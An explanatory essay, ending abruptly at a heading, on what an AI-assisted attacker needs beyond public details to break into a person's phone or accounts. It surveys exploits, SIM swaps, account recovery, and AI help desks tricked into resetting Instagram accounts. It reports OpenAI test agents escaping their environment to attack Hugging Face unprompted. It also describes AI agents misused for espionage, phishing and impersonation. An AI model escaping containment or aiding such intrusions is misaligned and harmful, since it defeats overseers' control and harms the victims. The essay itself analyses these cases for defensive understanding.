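# Entry points for AI-enabled cyberattacks: what an attacker needs beyond public information

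## What it means to break into a device

Breaking into a device, which specialists call a compromise, means gaining control of a phone or computer, or of an account or data on it, without the owner's permission. Until recently, people did this work themselves, using software. Since 2025, some attackers have handed large parts of it to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or command line so that they can carry out tasks with many steps. Whether such an agent could break into an ordinary person's phone, knowing only what is public about them, depends a good deal on what counts as breaking in.

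Suppose a stranger looks up an invented person, Joan Pettifer, and finds her name, her employer (a builders' merchant called Calder Timber), her email address and her phone number. These are public personal details, meaning facts that anyone can lawfully find. A password leaked from a shop's database would not count, even if the leak is now on an open website. The stranger does not know what model of phone Joan carries, whether she has installed the latest update, or which company stores her photographs.

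### Where a device meets strangers

Anyone with Joan's number can send her a message, and her phone has to process what arrives, some of it before she looks at the screen. It may have to identify the format of a picture, unpack a sound file or fetch the preview of a link. Google Project Zero (2026), a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, reports that the Google Messages app on Android phones now transcribes incoming audio automatically, so the phone decodes a stranger's sound file before the owner has opened the message. On the Pixel 9, a second program decodes the same audio, apparently to make messages searchable. The team warns that AI features like these could greatly increase the amount of software that a stranger can reach without any action by the owner.

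For the iPhone, Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* in effect lists such meeting points, because it describes what an optional high-security setting switches off. The setting blocks most types of message attachment, link previews, video calls from people the owner has not called in the past 30 days, invitations to shared albums, and certain complex web technologies. It also stops the phone from joining insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically and from accepting new configuration profiles, which are files that employers often use to change a device's settings. Ordinary calls and plain text messages still get through. Apple designed the setting for the very few people whom sophisticated attackers single out, so Joan probably leaves it off.

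A modern web page contains program code that the browser runs on the visitor's device, and an app may display material from companies its user has never heard of. ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* reports an extreme case from October 2026. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, found that the advertising firm Discover-Tech had profiled millions of people and let its customers infect selected phones when an advertisement appeared. The firm's advertisements ran in the language app Duolingo, German weather apps and Yahoo Mail, among others. Known targets included dozens of devices belonging to Al Jazeera journalists.

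Much of what Joan thinks of as being "on her phone", such as her mail, photo backups and work documents, is stored in accounts on other companies' servers. Before a server releases any of it, it performs authentication, a check that whoever is asking is the account's owner. Anything the server accepts as proof is a credential. A password is one, and so is a session token, the piece of data that keeps Joan signed in without retyping her password. Anyone who has the token can act as Joan from any machine, because the server can't check who is at the keyboard.

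### Three outcomes that people confuse

Suppose Joan learns that a stranger has been reading her messages, and asks whether someone has hacked her phone. She could mean that the stranger controls the whole device, controls one app or account, or can access data about her that a third party stores.

A Serbian case shows control of the whole device. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* reports Citizen Lab's finding, published in September 2026, that Pegasus, commercial spyware from NSO Group, had infected the phone of a member of the country's student protest movement. The operators had total access. They could read notes and encrypted messages, view pictures, and turn on the microphone and camera without any visible sign. They got in with an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what the attacker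 wants. This one arrived through Apple's iMessage and was zero-click, meaning it worked without any action by the user.

Citizen Lab believed that Apple had already fixed the flaw in a software version released in April 2025, yet the signs of infection dated from December 2025 and January 2026. A flaw that the software's maker has fixed, but that remains open on systems without the fix, is called an n-day. A zero-day is a flaw that someone attacks before the maker has released a fix. Attackers often use both types together. DarkSword, a set of ready-made iPhone exploits that several groups have used since at least November 2025, combined six flaws. Attackers had used three of them before Apple issued fixes, according to The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026). A zero-day becomes an n-day when the fix comes out, but each phone remains vulnerable until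 its owner installs the update.

One flaw will get an attacker into a phone, but an attack can need as many as six because phones keep programs apart. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that every app from an outside developer runs in a "sandbox", which bars it from reading other apps' files and from changing the device. An attacker who takes over one app therefore controls little beyond that app, and still needs privilege escalation, the step that turns limited access into full control. When Google Project Zero built a working attack on the Pixel 9, a flaw in the audio decoder gave the team access to only a restricted part of the phone. A second flaw, in a driver (software that operates a piece of hardware), gave them control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The team thought it remarkable that two flaws were enough, since some other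 platforms typically require a longer chain.

An attacker can take control of a single account without breaking into the phone. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a public warning issued in March by the US federal police and the US cybersecurity agency, described a campaign that had gained access to thousands of individual messaging accounts without breaking the apps or their encryption. FBI and CISA added in June that officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, were among those responsible. In a statement printed in Mediaite's *Secure Messaging App Warns ‘Government Officials and Journalists’ Had Accounts Stolen*, the messaging service Signal explained that attackers had taken over some users' accounts by posing as trusted contacts or as a nonexistent "Signal Support Bot" and asking for the code or PIN that protects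 the account. This is phishing, which means deceiving someone by message or call into giving up a credential or approving an action. Had Joan sent her code, the stranger could have written to her friends in her name but could not have reached her photographs or banking app. Her device would not have been hacked, although she might well describe it that way.

It can be hard for a victim to tell an account takeover from spyware on the phone, because in both cases an attacker reads their messages. Jacobs, in *New CISA alert*, describes attackers who used doctored QR codes to link their own device to a victim's messaging account. The linked device then silently received copies of new messages. The same alert covers spyware that reads messages on the phone before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Unlinking the attacker's device would end the account takeover but would not stop the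 spyware.

The remaining possibility is that attackers take Joan's data from an organization that holds it, without breaking into her phone or accounts. Attackers who used Anthropic's AI model Claude broke into Mexican government systems and, according to VentureBeat, took the records of 195 million taxpayers. That is more people than live in Mexico, so the figure presumably counts records. The attack did not involve the taxpayers' own phones. Similarly, if someone copied Calder Timber's payroll files, Joan's salary and home address would be exposed, but her phone would be as secure as before.

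Even a precise question about whether a device was broken into may have no available answer. Apple sends warnings to people it believes spyware operators have targeted, and a wave that began in late October 2026 reached users in 99 countries, including members of the German parliament. IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* notes that such a warning does not establish that an attack succeeded. Germany's information security office still told recipients to assume that it had, which seems sensible because a successful infection can be invisible to the owner.

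### The stages of an attack

Most attacks follow a similar sequence. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides it into survey, delivery, breach and affect. The attacker learns about the target, gets in, gains control, and then takes data or pursues another goal. A persistent attacker may repeat the sequence several times, using what one breach yields to prepare the next.

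DarkSword ran through the whole sequence in seconds, or at most minutes. Its operators planted a script on websites that their targets were likely to visit. The script checked each visitor's device and went further only if it found an iPhone with a vulnerable version of Apple's software. The exploits then took over the browser, broke out of its sandbox and gained full control of the phone. The kit collected passwords and other personal data, targeting cryptocurrency wallets in particular, sent the data off, and cleaned up after itself.

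The entry point is whatever first lets the attacker in, and it can be a flaw, a credential or a user approval. User approval here means an action by the legitimate user that admits the attacker, such as running a command, entering a code or granting an app access. The user may not realize what the action does. For example, Joan would be giving approval if she typed a code into a fake sign-in page, even if she thought the page was real.

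Security reports call this stage "initial access", a term from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK sorts behaviour first by goal, called a tactic, and then by method, called a technique. Reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation, collection and exfiltration (getting the data out) are all tactics. The catalogue lists 15 tactics for organisations' networks and 12 for phones. Older studies list 14 for networks because MITRE did not split one tactic into two until April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

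The initial access list for phones had eight techniques in August 2026. The descriptions below paraphrase MITRE. The last column, which lists what the attacker must be able to reach, is an inference from those descriptions.

| Technique | What happens | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation for Initial Access | Malicious input triggers a flaw in an app or the operating system | The phone, often over a network |
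| Drive-By Compromise | A web page attacks the browser of someone who visits it | A page the owner opens |
| Phishing | A deceptive message or call carries malicious content | The owner's inbox or number |
| Application Versioning | A harmless app turns malicious in a later update | An app the owner has installed |
| Supply Chain Compromise | The attacker alters hardware or software before the owner receives it | A manufacturer or supplier |
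| SIM Card Swap | The owner's number moves to the attacker's SIM card | The mobile operator |
| Lockscreen Bypass | The attacker gets past the lock screen | The phone itself, in the hand |
| Replication Through Removable Media | Malware or an exploit arrives over USB | A cable, charger or computer the phone connects to |

The list is the standard one, but it sorts by method, and the methods differ in which of the three outcomes they produce. A SIM swap, for instance, gives the attacker Joan's calls and text messages, including any sign-in codes sent by text, but not the photographs stored on her handset. MITRE makes a related distinction elsewhere in the mobile catalogue, between techniques that involve access to the device and effects on the network that an attacker can cause without that access.

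A laptop falls under MITRE's list for networks, which had 11 techniques in late 2025. Much of it overlaps with the list for phones. It also includes "valid accounts", the use of credentials that already work, and "trusted relationship", a way in through another organisation with legitimate access to the target. Neither has a counterpart among the eight techniques for phones. Both matter for Joan because Calder Timber's systems hold her work mail and much else from her working life.

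### What an AI agent changes

Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers when someone types to it, receives resources such as internet access and then works through a task, often with no one watching. In July 2026, around 700 agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and stole data over several days. No person had told them to. OpenAI had set them a test with some of the models' usual safeguards reduced, and the agents found a way out of their closed environment because they had concluded that Hugging Face held the solution. The episode shows that agents can carry out an intrusion by themselves, but it provides little direct evidence about attacks on a private person's phone because the target was a company's servers.

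Criminals and spies use the same technology on purpose. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches their users' requests against ATT&CK. Together, the accounts used AI for all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. About 69% sought help developing tools such as malware before an attack, but only 6.5% sought help moving between machines inside a network they had already entered. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so these shares may not hold for attackers in general, and a request for help doesn't prove that an attack worked.

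One group in the data ran an espionage campaign, disrupted by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude ran the commands itself and chose each next step as it went. The group used 30 techniques, an ordinary number that several low-risk accounts exceeded. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group was dangerous because an agent chained many stages together without a person in between, and that ATT&CK had no entry for this. According to MITRE, the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that focus on AI or depend on it.

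An agent can work at any stage of an attack, including the entry point, which matters most for Joan. What it would need there depends on the threat model, a description of who is attacking whom, with what knowledge and resources, and for what purpose. Here the attacker is a stranger with a capable AI agent and an internet connection who has never touched Joan's phone or laptop. The attacker knows her name, employer, email address and phone number, and wants control of either device or, failing that, of an account she uses on them. The question is what else the attacker would need.

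## The argument that public details are not enough

A stranger who knows only Joan's public details needs something more to break into her phone. The reasoning is short:

1. A device or account does what an outsider wants only if its software has a usable flaw, the outsider presents a valid credential, or the user (or something acting for the user) approves.
2. Public personal details are not flaws, credentials or approvals.
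3. Therefore, an attacker who has only those details needs at least one more thing.

Premise 1 follows from the way computers control access. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* describes the standard model, in which a part of the system called a guard checks who is making each request and what that person may do. To get past the guard, an outsider needs a flaw that makes the guard or the software behind it malfunction, a credential that makes the guard mistake the outsider for an authorized user, or the approval of an authorized user who makes the request on the outsider's behalf.

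"Flaw" has to cover setup mistakes as well as programming mistakes. Lampson points out that security depends on a system's setup as well as its code, and mentions a large company where more than half of the database servers had a blank administrator password. MITRE also counts misconfiguration among the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Lampson's paper excludes physical and human security, however, and most of the apparent exceptions to premise 1 involve one of those two areas.

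### Apparent exceptions

Physical access to a device puts more flaws and credentials within an attacker's reach, but the attacker still needs one that works. Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* includes the rule that a computer is no longer yours once a bad actor has unrestricted physical access to it. Yet when Serbian police confiscated a student activist's Android phone in December 2024, it was locked, and possession alone did not get them in. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite Zero-Day Exploit Used to Target Phone of Serbian Student Activist* (2025) traces the way in to flaws in how the phone handled USB devices. The exploit let customers of Cellebrite, a maker of forensic tools, get past the lock screen, according to The Hacker News' *Cellebrite’s Zero-Day Exploit* (2025). The alternatives listed in MITRE's *Lockscreen Bypass* (2017) are to guess the passcode or watch the owner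 enter it.

An old laptop with an unencrypted disk is harder to reconcile with the premise, because a thief can move the disk to another computer and read it without a password. The premise still holds if the missing encryption counts as a flaw in the setup, but that stretches the meaning of "flaw".

A poisoned software update can depend on deceiving the person who publishes the software, even when the person who installs it seems to make no mistake. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into two releases of Axios, a package that programmers build into their own software. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's account. The attackers had posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a notice that something on their computer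 was out of date. They installed the missing item, which gave the attackers control of the computer and the credentials for publishing Axios. The malicious releases stayed online for up to three hours.

The attack began with one person's approval and continued with a stolen credential. It could then reach other computers because their owners had already chosen to trust whatever Axios published, either directly or through programs working for them. Similarly, MITRE notes that when a phone app turns malicious, users may have granted its permissions while it was still harmless.

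Lampson says that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way to break into a system. A bribed technician at Joan's mobile operator or at Calder Timber would sign in for the attacker with a valid credential that isn't Joan's. Attackers can also steal such a credential, as they may have done at Stryker, a medical device maker, in March 2026. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a service through which employers manage staff devices, to issue a command to erase all connected devices. An unnamed employee said these included personal phones with Microsoft Outlook installed. A Reddit post quoted in Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* attributes the attack to stolen access to administrator accounts. If these reports are right, people lost what was on their own phones without doing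 anything wrong.

Attackers can also steal credentials from a target's suppliers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025. Some attackers broke into online software providers, stole keys and access tokens, and used them to enter the providers' customers' systems. Others took over access that a different group had already gained. The median time for such a hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware straight away.

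Mandiant's figures for cloud systems, reported by SecurityWeek, list third-party compromise (17% of intrusions) and insider threats (14%) separately from stolen credentials (16%) and exploits (6%). "Third party" and "insider" describe where an attack came from rather than how the attacker got in. Separating them is useful because a company guards against a dishonest employee differently from a software flaw, but a key stolen from a supplier still works only because the customer's system accepts it as a credential.

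Premise 1 therefore holds, although partly because its terms are so broad. If an entirely new attack worked, one could always say that the system had a flaw because it did something its owner did not want. That makes the premise close to a definition, so no experiment is likely to refute it. It is still useful for examining any reported attack, because it leads us to ask what let the attacker in and who that belonged to. For Joan, the answer may be a credential she doesn't know about, held by a company she has never dealt with.

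### When a public detail is a credential

Premise 2 is false as it stands, because a system may accept a credential that isn't secret. Lampson mentions users whose password is their first name. If Joan's password were "Joan", a stranger who knew her name and email address might already have everything her mail provider asks for. The same would be true if a help line accepted her birth date as proof of identity and the date were on a public profile.

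The premise that public details are not credentials holds only if no system accepts them as credentials. An attacker may therefore need no further information about Joan, but still has to find a system with a careless check. Finding one might take a few guesses if the password is something like "Joan".

### What an agent can find for itself

A more serious objection is that a capable AI agent could start with Joan's public details and find the missing entry point on its own. AI systems have already found ways into software that nobody had pointed out to them. The best example for phones is in *WeWorm* (2026), in which the security firm Calif describes a demonstration worm it built for the Chinese messaging app WeChat. A worm is a program that spreads from device to device by itself. This one called a phone, took over its WeChat account while the phone was still ringing, and used that account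 to call the next phone. The victim did not have to answer. Declining the call stopped the attempt, but an attacker could try again while the victim was asleep.

Calif's AI found the flaw in July 2026. People working with AI built a first exploit after about two days and the worm a week later. Calif says AI did most of the work, while the team decided what to target and how to test it safely.

Even so, a stranger with only Joan's phone number could not have used the worm on her directly, because the caller had to be on the victim's friend list. Calif argues that this is not much of a barrier, since an attacker can take over a friend's account first, but that friend must then have a weakness the attacker can exploit. The exploit also took over only the WeChat account, and controlling the whole phone would have required further flaws. By August 28, WeChat's owner, Tencent, had blocked the exploit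 for all users.

Researchers quoted in TechRadar's *A dangerous Zoom screen-sharing bug could have let hackers hijack other devices* say that one person used publicly available AI to build an exploit for a flaw in the video-calling program Zoom in less than a day, work that would once have taken an elite team months. But a similar condition applied, since an attacker had to join or host a meeting with the victim, according to CIS's *A Vulnerability in Zoom Clients Could Allow for Remote Code Execution*. CIS, a US nonprofit that issues security advisories, rated the risk to home users as low.

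In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a worm that examined each machine it reached and worked out its own attack, whereas an ordinary worm repeats a fixed one. Live Science reports that it spread through about 62% of a simulated company network of 33 machines in a week. But the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly pointed out to Fortune (2026) that the researchers had made the targets vulnerable on purpose. He added that monitoring and sign-in checks at a real company could change the outcome dramatically. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can find existing flaws, but it is a poor guide to how many an ordinary network contains.

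Criminals have begun to use AI for the same purpose. In May, Google announced the first known case of an attacker developing a zero-day exploit with AI (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*).

The objection is therefore right that an attacker may need nothing at the start beyond public details, a capable agent and time to run it. The argument still holds, because it is about what must exist for the attack to succeed. A burglar who tries every door in a street needs no key, but does need one door to be unlocked. Similarly, an agent that starts with Joan's email address can get into her phone only if there is a flaw, a credential or a willing person for it to find.

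A willing person differs slightly from the other items on that list. Joan's approval doesn't exist until she gives it, and a persuasive message may be what leads her to give it. Beforehand, she only has to be open to persuasion by that message on that day, and an attacker can't look that up as they could a software version.

The argument therefore provides very little evidence about whether Joan is safe. It would be sound whether flaws were rare and cost millions to find or every phone contained one that an agent could find for ten dollars, which would put Joan in serious danger. Her safety depends on how common entry points are and how much it costs to find them.

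Software flaws, at least, are plentiful. Lampson observed long before AI agents that widely used systems often have thousands of bugs and still have many happy users, because ordinary use never triggers most of the bugs. Mediasat's *OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find about 35 flaws in Apple devices* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Calif found flaws in almost the whole Apple range with a new model specialised in security work. They used one of the flaws to build an exploit that removes the protection of Lockdown Mode, the iPhone's high-security setting. The same model helped find more than 2,000 bugs in Linux, the operating system core that Android also uses, and develop working exploits for 948 of them. More than half of the Linux bugs had therefore not yielded a working exploit, and even a working exploit may require access that a stranger lacks.

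Infections appear to be much rarer than flaws. Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) cites the security firm iVerify's estimate of 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 consumer iPhones and iPads that the firm monitors. Its customers may not resemble Joan. The true rate could also be higher, because restarting a phone can erase the traces of an infection.

### What a threat model must specify

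According to the *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a threat model has to cover the defence as well as the attack. The question "Can AI hack this device?" can't be answered without a threat model that specifies at least the target, the time available, the budget, the attacker's starting access and the device's patch state (which security fixes it has installed). The table shows two versions of the question, with invented values.

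| Element | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Joan's phone in particular | The phone of anyone at Calder Timber |
| Time | A weekend | A year |
| Budget | $100 | $1 million |
| Starting access | Joan's public details | An account on the victim's list of contacts |
| Patch state | All updates installed | No updates for a year |

The answer could easily be "no" to one version of the question and "yes" to the other. The threat model for Joan specifies the target and the starting access, but not yet the time, the budget or the patch state.

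The choice of target matters because many attackers don't care whom they hit. Help Net Security describes a version of DarkSword, a set of iPhone exploits, that began infecting a phone when an Instagram advertisement loaded. Another operation sent shoppers from ordinary online stores to a page that launched DarkSword only on iPhones with certain older software. These criminals can wait for a vulnerable phone to turn up, but someone targeting Joan needs an attack that works on the phone she has.

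The meaning of a test result can depend on the attacker's starting access and the target's configuration. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, reports that this OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In one success, the model took over part of a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox. Under ordinary settings, the attack would have required another flaw. In another, it altered text messages on an up-to-date mobile device, starting from an app that already had permission to read them. A stranger who knows only someone's phone number has no such app on that person's phone. Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

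A software update can make public details of a flaw useless to an attacker. *Hackers Target iPhones and Android Phones* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Sekoia disclosed in November and attributed to a Russian-linked espionage group. The attack started when someone visited an infected website, but it worked only on phones with particular outdated software, and current updates protected against it. Updating does not protect against a zero-day, however. Kutscher estimates that exploitation starts, on average, seven days before the fix comes out.

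An attacker can partly trade money for time. According to Mediasat, GPT-6 Cyber finds and exploits flaws twice as fast as the older GPT-6.1 Sol, but finding the same number costs about 17 times as much. An attacker rushing to use a flaw before it is fixed might pay that, while a patient one would choose the cheaper model. Microsoft says perfect security is impossible, so defenders should raise the attacker's costs and reduce what an attack brings in. Joan, who works for a builders' merchant, probably offers a modest return, so the cost of getting into her phone may protect her more than any technical impossibility does.

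## What public details let an attacker do

Joan Pettifer's name, employer, email address and phone number will rarely give an attacker access to anything by themselves, but an attacker can use each of them in three ways. A detail can show where to send a message or place a call. It can help make a story believable. It can also serve as a secret, like a password, if a system wrongly accepts it as proof that whoever supplies it is Joan.

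| Detail | As an address | In a story | As a supposed secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Leads to her social media profiles, where strangers may be able to message her | Lets a message greet her, or lets the attacker pose as her | A password made from her name |
| Employer | Calder Timber's switchboard, which may put a caller through | Suggests a sender she would trust, such as the payroll office | The answer to "Where do you work?" |
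| Email address | Her inbox | A web search for it may turn up her interests | Some support desks treat a message that seems to come from it as hers |
| Phone number | Calls, texts and messaging apps | Lets a caller pose as her mobile operator | Many services assume that whoever receives texts at this number is Joan |

Joan can't do much to stop attackers from contacting her, because customers need to reach her through the same phone number and email address. A phone number is sometimes all an attacker needs to deliver a zero-click exploit, if the phone has a suitable flaw. Many websites also use an email address as the user name, so a stranger who knows Joan's can ask a shop to reset her password. The shop will normally send the reset link to Joan, so the stranger gains nothing.

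Her employer is probably the most useful of the four details for building a story, but an AI agent can begin with less. In *When LLMs Go Online*, a study from the South Korean university KAIST, Kim, Song and colleagues gave agents only a person's email address. The agents searched the web for its owner, thought of a situation in which that person might expect an email, and chose a plausible sender. In a survey, up to 47% of participants said they would click the link in the message written for them.

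An attacker can also tell the story to someone else in Joan's name. The KAIST agents wrote social media posts in the voice of real professors, starting from a name and a university. Three language models judged the posts, and rated up to 94% as authentic when the post recommended research on AI. That fell to at most 74% when the post claimed that language models were highly secure against misuse, which the models rated as unlikely for a computer scientist to say. Human reviewers of a sample agreed with the models' ratings more than 90% of the time. A message from "Joan" to Calder Timber's office manager would be easier to write than either kind of post, since it could be two lines long.

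### How much an agent can find

Kim and colleagues also measured how well agents collect personal details. Given only the names of ten leading universities, an agent listed each university's computer science professors and then looked for their contact details, searching the web, opening pages and following links without human help. The models dated from July 2024. The percentages below are shares of the professors whose names the agent had found.

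| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors found | 570 | 612 |
| Email address | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office address | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number | 71.4% | 62.4% |

The study's abstract reports the 95.9% as "precision", which makes the agent sound more reliable than it was. The researchers asked for each professor's details five times and counted a success if at least one of the five answers matched what was online. An attacker who received several different phone numbers would not know which was right, but could try them all with little effort. With GPT-4o, each task took about ten seconds and cost about two cents.

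Most of this ability came from web access. Without it, Claude produced 1,384 names, only 795 of them correct. An agent that could search but not open pages did poorly on phone numbers and office addresses, because the short extracts in search results often mixed up several professors' details. Google's Gemini refused to collect the details.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what an AI agent could find out about people beyond their contact details. The researchers gave the agent the names and main affiliations of 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference. The agent searched, read the results, recorded facts, and used those facts to refine its searches. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it recorded about 96 facts per person, and human checkers found 93% of them correct. Human experts given the same job recorded about 15 facts, all correct.

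The experts used slightly more web pages than the agent and finished a little sooner, in 18 minutes compared with 21. The agent's advantage came from taking far more information from each page. But it made about seven mistakes per person, and a wrong fact in a message to Joan could give the attacker away.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so current agents can probably do better. The subjects of both studies were also unusually easy to look up. Academics publish their contact details as part of the job, and Chen and colleagues describe their sample as a "worst-case" test. Even at the universities, the KAIST agents found less about students, who had published less about themselves.

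People outside universities can be much harder to find. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) set out to survey the owners of 1,494 AI agents, starting from the owners' accounts on the social network X, which does not show users' email addresses. It found a usable public address for only 58 of them, or 4%. An attacker might have found more by ignoring the rules of the 116 websites that disallowed automated collection. Still, 4% is far below the earlier 96%, largely because of what people had chosen to publish. Joan is probably somewhere in between. Her email address and number are public, but a builders' merchant has less reason than a university to post her career history.

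### Facts that pass for passwords

Some services check identity by asking for facts that only the right person is supposed to know, a practice called knowledge-based verification. Security questions about a first pet's name, a mother's maiden name, or the street where someone grew up are the familiar form. An attacker can answer them if the information is public, for example in an old photo caption.

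An attacker may also be able to work out an answer that was never published. Chen and colleagues give the example of a blog post whose author complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" and recalls watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are a peculiarity of Melbourne's roads and *Twin Peaks* dates from the early 1990s, so a language model can infer the writer's city and approximate age. Someone who has carefully kept their birth year off the internet may still have revealed it several times through details like these.

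NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now forbid services to verify identity by asking personal questions, though services may still use such questions as an additional check for fraud. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* also bar services from prompting users to set security questions when they choose a password. NIST writes these rules for US federal agencies, so private companies can still ask security questions, such as the name of a customer's first pet.

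Services still use the questions partly because people lose their credentials. If Joan forgets her password or loses her phone, each service has to let her back in without the proof it normally requires. An attacker who can pass this process, called account recovery, doesn't need the password.

NIST recognises four general methods of account recovery. Joan can use a recovery code the service gave her earlier, receive a new code at an address already on file, have one sent to a friend she named in advance, or repeat the identity check she went through when she joined. The service must notify her of any recovery, so that she hears about one she didn't request. A service may also let a support agent handle the recovery, but only after a documented risk analysis.

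None of the four methods depends on a fact that a stranger could look up, but most depend on Joan's control of something else, often her mailbox. NIST doesn't allow services to use email as a second check at sign-in, but it does allow them to send recovery codes by email. An attacker who gets into Joan's mailbox may therefore be able to recover many of her other accounts.

### Moving a phone number

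Services also send codes by text message, so attackers may attempt a SIM swap. They pose as the customer and ask the mobile operator to move the customer's number to a new SIM card.

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) tested how well US carriers guarded against this. The Princeton team opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five carriers, and used them for at least a week. In the summer of 2019, research assistants called customer service, said their SIM card seemed faulty, and asked to move the number to a new one. They answered questions as if they knew only the customer's name and phone number, which is less than the stranger knows about Joan.

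All five carriers used checks that a stranger could pass. Several asked about the latest payment or recent calls, which anyone could create by topping up a prepaid account or ringing its owner. Callers generally had to pass only one check, even after failing several others. In nine calls across two carriers, staff moved the number without a single correct answer. One AT&T representative let a caller keep guessing a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer. NIST's 2025 guidelines address this last problem for formal identity checks by requiring services to prevent failed applicants from working out which of their answers were right.

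Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that offered sign-in codes by text and found 17 where an attacker could take over an account with a SIM swap alone. These sites used text messages both to confirm a sign-in and to reset a forgotten password, so an attacker who had stolen the number could reset the password and then receive the sign-in code. On many of the other sites, the default or recommended settings would have stopped an attacker who had the number but not the password.

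The acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, later said the study had found that "four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States are successful". The study can't support a claim that broad, because it measured simulated attempts on prepaid accounts, which made up about 21% of US mobile connections at the time. A small, informal test of ordinary monthly contracts suggested that some carriers checked those customers more carefully.

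Some of the weaknesses have since been fixed. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers, and in November 2023 the FCC adopted rules requiring carriers to improve their checks. NIST now restricts the use of codes sent over the phone network. Services that use them must offer an alternative, and should check for warning signs such as a recent SIM change before sending a code. The 2019 results are therefore a poor guide to how a carrier would treat a caller today, but they are better evidence that a check that looks strict on paper can fail during a friendly phone call.

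### Help desks, human and automated

Support staff at any company that resets passwords, not just at mobile operators, can hand over an account. They have to decide whether the person asking is the customer, while their job is to help. Companies have begun to give this work to AI, and in spring 2026 attackers used one such system to take over Instagram accounts.

Meta, Instagram's owner, had introduced an AI support assistant that could help users who had lost access to their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, released by pro-Iranian hackers, that purportedly showed how to use the assistant to take over an account. In the video, the attacker connected from an internet address near the target's usual location, asked for a password reset, and told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which verified only that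 the attacker could read mail there, and the attacker used the code to reset the password.

Some hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, and others took short user names, which collectors buy for large sums. A filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to April 17, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31. The true number may be lower, because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners. Meta gave this reason when it reported 37 possible victims in Nebraska and called that figure an upper bound.

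It is less clear that anyone talked the AI into a mistake. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter to Nebraska's attorney general, blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address supplied was the one on the account. Meta says the AI tool worked as intended. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, but it fits the video, in which the attacker simply asks. Either way, the entry point was a flaw in Meta's system, and the attacker needed little more than the account name.

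The attackers who hijacked Instagram accounts through Meta's AI chatbot probably did not bypass two-factor authentication, a second check in addition to the password, although The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that they did. Meta says the attackers could sign in only where the owner had not turned the second check on, and the hackers said their method failed against accounts that had it. The Decoder also repeats a security blog's claim that when Meta asked for a video selfie, attackers generated one from the victim's public Instagram photos. If that is true, Joan's face belongs on the list of public details that a system may wrongly accept as proof.

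Other companies' chatbots have had a similar flaw involving email addresses. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher who earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws in customer-service chatbots. Some of these chatbots accepted the sender's address on an email as evidence of who had written it. Attackers have long known how to forge that address, so a stranger who knew Joan's email address could have passed for her. De Ceukelaire used this flaw to make a chatbot send a deceptive message from the company's mailbox, which a recipient would have had good reason to trust.

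Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares these systems to human support staff, whom attackers have long deceived in the same way. The comparison is fair, but deceiving an employee affects one customer at a time, while anyone who hears about a flaw in an automated system can use it. Instructions for the Instagram method spread through several Telegram channels on a single day.

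### What leaked data adds

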